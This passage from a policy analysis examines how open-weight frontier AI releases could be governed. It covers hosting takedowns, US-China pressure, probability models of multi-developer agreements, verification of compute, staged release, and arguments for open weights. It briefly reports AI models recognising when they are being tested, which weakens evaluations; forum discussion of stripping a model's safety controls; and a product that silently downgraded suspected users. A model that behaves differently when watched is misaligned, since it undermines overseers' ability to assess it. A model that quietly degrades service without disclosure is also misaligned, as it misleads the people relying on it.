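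A host can remove only the copies it holds. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to delete Kimi K3.1 Pro, users could still get it from ModelScope, Alibaba's model repository, or from anyone who had saved it. The compressed model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive, though running it takes a server. Platforms can recognise an exact copy by the file's digital fingerprint, but compressing or retraining the model changes that fingerprint. R Street reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how to strip its safety controls.

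An Entity List designation restricts what suppliers may send to the listed company but doesn't restrict downloads from it, so it would not by itself make hosts such as Hugging Face remove the company's models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has published every model since GLM-5 while listed. Full Treasury sanctions would be more serious because they generally forbid Americans to deal with a company, and Hugging Face's lawyers would have to decide whether the site could keep the company's models online.

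Hosting platforms would be most useful in the first days after a release. If the large ones agreed not to carry a frontier model until its developer had published dangerous-capability results, a company like Moonshot would lose visibility and paying customers by skipping the tests. It could still upload the weights elsewhere, so the agreement would mainly influence developers that want a large legitimate market.

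| Lever | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Training, and the developer's own service | Models already published, and Chinese-made chips |
| Defences against distillation | Training that relies on American answers | A developer's own research |
| Entity List | The company's purchases of US technology | Anyone downloading its models |
| EU AI Act | Release into the EU market | Companies with little to lose in Europe, and existing copies |
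| Rules for hosts | New downloads and rented access | Private copies and foreign platforms |
| Bans on government use | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |

### Whether pressure leads to coordination

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the fullest case for pressure. McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, argues there that Beijing will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up, and that tighter chip controls could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have more to fear from American AI, so it would want an agreement that also restrained the United States. China would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect stronger American models to detect cheating.

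McGuire rejects two alternatives. One is to loosen the controls, which would mean trusting Beijing to behave well once it had caught up. The other is to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow quickly signed their first agreements. Waiting would be gambling that the disaster would frighten both sides without ruining them.

Events since May show at least that contact can continue under pressure. MOFCOM asked for dialogue in the same statement in which it threatened countermeasures, and Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after BIS announced the chip rule. But there is little sign that pressure has produced concessions. China's draft export controls would still license open releases almost automatically. McGuire could fairly answer that the past few months are a poor test of the argument, because it depends on a wide lead that does not exist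 yet.

The week of Kimi K3 is a good example for critics of combining safety with rivalry. Kratsios accused Moonshot on 22 July, and the next day the US testing centre CAISI published its joint assessment with Britain of the model's hacking ability. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides who goes on the Entity List, so a Moonshot executive asked to give CAISI early access to the next model could reasonably fear that the results would be used to support sanctions. The testers seem to have been fair, since they placed K3 well behind the best American models, but giving them access would still be risky for the company. Britain's institute, or one in Singapore, would be easier for Moonshot to work with.

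Remler's report shows how safety risks can be mixed with other national concerns without bad faith. It assesses biological weapons and cyberattacks alongside censorship, industrial dominance and dependence on Chinese technology. All of these may matter to the United States, but a Chinese developer can address the first two by testing a model and delaying its release, while it can address the others only by being less successful.

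The main weakness of American pressure as a safety tool is that it does not depend on how safely a developer behaves. If Moonshot tested every model thoroughly and withheld the dangerous ones, it would still face the chip rule and the accusation of distillation. The pressure also depends on trade diplomacy, since Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed action against Megaspeed to protect relations with China. A developer has a reason to change its release policy only if it gets something in return, such as a chip licence or a place on American cloud platforms. The EU comes closer to offering this, because a company that does the tests can keep its access to the EU market.

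## Whether an agreement can hold among many developers

A developer that delays a model loses customers, so it wants to know whether its rivals will wait too before it agrees to do so. Several companies now publish strong models within months of one another, and a rule that binds all but one of them may not keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. Promises among many separate companies are fragile, but restraint can still be worthwhile, contrary to what some in the industry conclude. A delay can be useful even if it is temporary, and some kinds of agreement keep much of their value when one developer stays out.

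### The futility argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Other developers will soon publish comparable models, whatever this developer does.
2. Anyone who wants to misuse the capability can use those models instead.
3. A developer that holds back loses users, income and influence to those that do not.
4. So one developer's restraint costs it its position and buys no safety.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies this reasoning to pausing development. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise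 to pause dangerous AI development*.

The argument is stronger for open weights, because a rival's published model is available to everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel noted in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A second version of the futility argument concerns training methods. When DeepSeek released R1, it described how it had trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Models trained this way get better at pursuing a goal over many steps, and some safety researchers worry that they also learn to pursue it in ways nobody wanted. On this view, there is no longer any point in holding back from such training, because every competent laboratory knows the method.

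### How well the premises hold up

Rivals quickly publish comparable models. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told WIRED in April 2026 that the world should prepare for hacking ability like Claude Mythos Preview's to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos in Anthropic's attack-writing tests, was free to download within about six months.

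The phrase "whatever this developer does" is harder to defend, because followers depend partly on leaders. For example, better American defences against distillation contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5. If a leading laboratory slowed down, some of its followers would too. MiniMax can reasonably say that its restraint would change little, but Anthropic and OpenAI have less reason to say so. Moonshot is in between, since it follows the American frontier but other open developers can learn from its weights.

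Whether attackers can simply switch to another model depends on who they are. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, separates well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. A spy agency can steal a model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries. An opportunistic attacker uses whatever is free and easy. Many defenders, such as small hospitals, also have few alternatives. In Commey's model, releasing the weights adds this much to a group's expected capability after *t* years:

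added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the group would otherwise find a substitute. For a spy agency with a high *λ*, the release soon adds almost nothing. For an opportunistic attacker whose *λ* is near zero, it adds nearly the full *q*. Withholding a model therefore gives some protection against such attackers until a rival publishes a similar one. It can also backfire if it delays defenders longer than it delays capable attackers.

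The delay is most useful if defenders get the model first. Commey gives the probability that they deploy a protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here *μ* is the defenders' yearly rate of deployment, *λ* is the attackers' yearly rate of finding a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the delay in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, so defenders take just under five months on average to deploy and attackers take a little over a year to find a substitute.

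| Delay before public release | Chance that defenders get there first |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% |
| 3 months | 42% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 1 year | 70% |

These rates are assumptions, so the percentages are only a guide, but they suggest that a two-week delay, like the one for GLM-5.3, is too short unless defenders work very fast. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, a two-week delay would succeed about 62% of the time, so helping them repair software faster may do more good than delaying release by several extra months. If a rival releases a comparable model after three months, a planned six-month delay is about as useful as a three-month one.

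Developers usually do lose something by holding back, especially a start-up with one flagship model. The obvious remedy is to make restraint conditional. Anthropic has made a set of commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Moonshot could promise to withhold the weights of any model that scores above a certain level on hacking tests, as long as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did the same. Such promises protect a company from being the only one to wait, but a company that cannot see its rivals' test results will probably assume they are breaking the promise and release its own weights.

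Companies are also poor judges of whether restraint is worthwhile. As Commey points out, closed access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it improves security. Open release can attract users and undercut a competitor while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

The argument about R1 is right that nobody can make a published method secret again, but a laboratory also needs chips, engineers and good practice tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point about published models, which most people can use but not improve. Developers also choose which tasks to reward, and Moonshot left hacking exercises out of K3.1 Pro's training although it knew how to include them. Developers can therefore still show restraint in training large models, though probably no rule could control the training of small ones.

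### Eight promises or one licence

Suppose eight developers could publish a model above some agreed danger threshold, and each independently keeps the agreement with probability 0.95. The chance that all eight keep it is

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

If eight developers each independently have a 95% chance of keeping the agreement, there is still about a one in three chance that at least one of them publishes. If each developer's reliability rises to 99%, the chance that all eight keep the agreement is about 92%. With twelve developers at 95%, it is 54%. If the 95% figure covers only one year, the chance that all eight developers keep the agreement for three years is just 29%.

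Companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent. If each of the eight has a 5% chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is between 60%, if no two ever break it together, and 95%, if they all break it together or not at all. With open weights, the first breach causes most of the harm because anyone can copy the model.

If each of eight developers independently keeps an agreement with probability 0.95, the chance of no breach is 66%. If all eight instead need a licence from one state authority, and the authority upholds the agreement with probability 0.95, that chance rises to 95%. But if the authority abandons the agreement, nothing restrains the developers, and all eight breach it at once. The expected number of breaches is therefore the same in both cases, 8 × 0.05 = 0.4.

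The best arrangement keeps both checks, so that a dangerous release can happen only if the authority fails and at least one company takes advantage of the failure.

| Arrangement | Chance of no breach | Chance that all eight publish |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate promises | 66% | Practically zero |
| One licence, with companies publishing whatever it allows | 95% | 5% |
| One licence and eight separate promises | 98% | Practically zero |

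China's draft export controls (Announcement No. 48) would require a licence to publish the largest models but would grant it automatically. This automatic approval is a reason to keep company pledges even after a licence exists.

Under a licence, the eight developers no longer each decide whether to follow the rule, but testers must still judge each model. If they independently miss a danger in 5% of dangerous models, the chance that they catch all eight is again only 66%. A single authority can also repeat the same mistake across all eight models, for example by setting the threshold too high to help a national champion, or so low that it blocks harmless models. A second testing body would make such mistakes less likely.

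An agreement between the United States and China would need two licences. If each government is 95% reliable, the chance that both uphold it is about 90%, still much higher than the chance that eight separate promises are all kept.

### What inspectors could check

A rule about open weights should concern things that inspectors can observe or measure, rather than intent. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support the cyber-theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. Kimmel considers the agreement unenforceable because neither country trusted the other to judge intent.

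| Rule | What inspectors need | What each side reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training compute | A list of data centres, visits, and records of what the chips did | Where its computing power is, and something about how it trains models |
| Tests before release | The model with its refusals disabled, and a digital fingerprint of the tested files | The developer reveals capabilities before launch, and the tester reveals some of its methods |
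| Decision to release | The test report and the agreed threshold | The reasons for the decision |
| Later modification | Access to every computer that might run a copy | More than any country would accept |

**Training compute.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Each of the six could eventually provide evidence by itself, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods today. The methods that rely on people need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

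Inspectors could also visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Kimmel is less hopeful about repeating this, because China is hesitant to offer that kind of transparency and seems to prefer to catch up rather than negotiate while it is behind.

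Companies fear that inspectors will steal their models and code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this risk. The inspector records a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If a question arises later, the operator has to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. The inspector does not need to see all the data in the meantime.

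Hidden data centres are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably spot sites with the power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly from their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. A 1,000-chip site running at 40% of its maximum speed would still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about ten months.

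A compute limit also becomes outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Researchers disagree about where to set the limit initially. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the four proposals with a fixed limit would ban training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

Hidden training is less of a concern with open-weight developers than with militaries, because companies like Moonshot want the world to notice their models. A developer could still understate how much computation it used. If the agreement also restricted training methods, inspectors could use automated tools to review code and data, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, but the review would cover only the chips they monitor.

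**Tests before release.** Testers can record a fingerprint of the model files they examine before release, and anyone can later confirm that the developer published the same files. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that this has made testing before release less reliable.

If a company broke an agreement not to publish a model's weights, everyone could see it, but only once it was too late to prevent. Secretly giving someone a copy would be much harder to detect. Barnett calls proving that someone has deleted every copy of a model an unsolved problem, since the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte.

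Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, an installation far too small for satellites to identify. Large hosting companies could watch for dangerous modifications made on their own servers after release, but nobody could watch for those made elsewhere. Testers therefore have to try the likely modifications themselves before release.

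### Four designs for an agreement

| Design | Who must agree | If a developer in a third country does not |
|---|---|---|
| A capability threshold above which nobody publishes weights | Every government whose developers can reach it | The capability becomes public, and everyone else's restraint has only delayed it |
| Staged release, with time for defenders | Each developer and the defenders it chooses | Its release may cut the time short, but finished repairs still help |
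| Reciprocal testing | The developers and a testing body on each side | Testers can examine its model only after it comes out |
| Common incident reports | Governments, and the companies that supply the information | Its own incidents may stay secret, but the others still warn each other |

A shared threshold would do the most to prevent misuse, but it also depends most on everyone taking part. Barnett thinks a US-China agreement could work because the two countries dominate AI and could each bring in their allies. That would become harder if more countries developed frontier models. France already has Mistral, which publishes open weights, so an agreement between the US and China alone would not be enough.

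The threshold also needs a rule for what happens if a company in a third country publishes a model with the forbidden capability, because Moonshot and Amazon will not then want to withhold theirs indefinitely. The agreement could lift the restriction on that capability once independent testers confirmed that it was freely available. The testers should decide this, because a company could always find some rival model that seemed good enough to justify its own release.

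Staged release works much better when some developers stay outside the agreement. If a bank repairs a flaw that Moonshot's unreleased model found, the repair also protects the bank from attackers using a model published elsewhere. One developer can start without waiting for the others. A Chinese company could give foreign defenders early access through an API, and ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed export controls would not cover such access. The method is less useful against biological weapons, since a country can't protect its population from a new pathogen as quickly as a company can update software.

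In reciprocal testing, an American or British institute would examine Chinese models before release, and a Chinese body would examine American ones. Chinese developers would have little reason to take part if only their own models were examined. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) suggests a useful role for third countries. It criticizes Washington and Beijing for focusing on who may have AI and neglecting what the models do, which it says Britain's AI Security Institute could credibly judge.

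Incident reports require the least from each side. Kimmel recommends starting with incidents and risks that the two governments have already observed. These reports would prevent few releases by themselves, but they could go through the planned US-China incident channel and give testers new behaviour to look for. American companies may worry that sharing such information with rivals breaks antitrust law. Uren describes a bill in Congress that would protect them when they share information about AI security risks, though its main aim is to counter distillation by Chinese companies.

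### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights object that rules of this kind could do more harm than good. In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter defending open weights, signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe because people can break into or misuse them (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Many of them would profit from open models, but their argument is sound. For example, the attack on Hugging Face that month came from a closed-model developer's own experiment.

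Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can test a downloaded model as often as they like, and the company cannot quietly change it the way a closed provider can. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 at first switched users whose requests looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected.

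Wider access is the other main benefit. Chatham House cites an estimate that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones, and warns that a British ban would hurt firms that cannot afford American prices. Commey reports that one long cyber exercise cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. The lower prices help both small security teams and criminals.

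Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, open release after a head start for defenders in 31%, closed access in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, but they make a general rule against open weights hard to defend.

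None of this shows that every model should be open. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released* accepts that open weights help safety research, but offers one person's rough guess that releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Some prominent supporters of openness also accept an exception for biological threats. Open Forum's *Balance of terror* points out that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, exempts them from his argument that widely shared AI lets defenders keep up with attackers. The disagreement with these supporters is then about how dangerous a model must be before its weights are withheld.

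Astral Codex Ten argues that campaigners should wait until the first serious hacking or bioterrorism incident to demand restrictions, because governments would probably act quickly then and earlier demands would waste campaigners' influence. It acknowledges that AI may improve too fast for a small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. Waiting is also riskier with open weights than with closed ones, because the model that caused the first incident would remain available. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on the tests and the threshold now, even if the restriction takes effect later.

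### Whether a threshold would entrench American companies

Chinese developers have good reason to suspect that a threshold would favour their American rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling models above the threshold through their own servers, but Moonshot, which had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3, would struggle to do so. Countries that rely on free Chinese models would have to buy access to the most capable models from a few American companies, which could raise prices or cut off access.

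One reply is that a narrow threshold would affect few models. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish a model once they can show that its risks are manageable, so most models would stay open. A narrow threshold helps less if it concerns hacking, because the best coding models are also good at hacking, and many customers pay for coding.

A fairer agreement would also place duties on closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A model above the threshold would need strong safeguards, protection against theft and outside testing before its developer could sell access to it. The agreement could also let Moonshot license its withheld models to approved hosts in several countries, which would give the company income without requiring more servers of its own. Each extra host would increase the risk of theft, so the hosts would need inspections too.

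The restriction should also have an end date. If testers had to justify it again every six months, American companies could not count on a permanent advantage, and developers could publish the weights once defences had caught up. Defences against biological weapons might take many years to catch up, so Chinese developers would be giving up more and would probably expect something in return.
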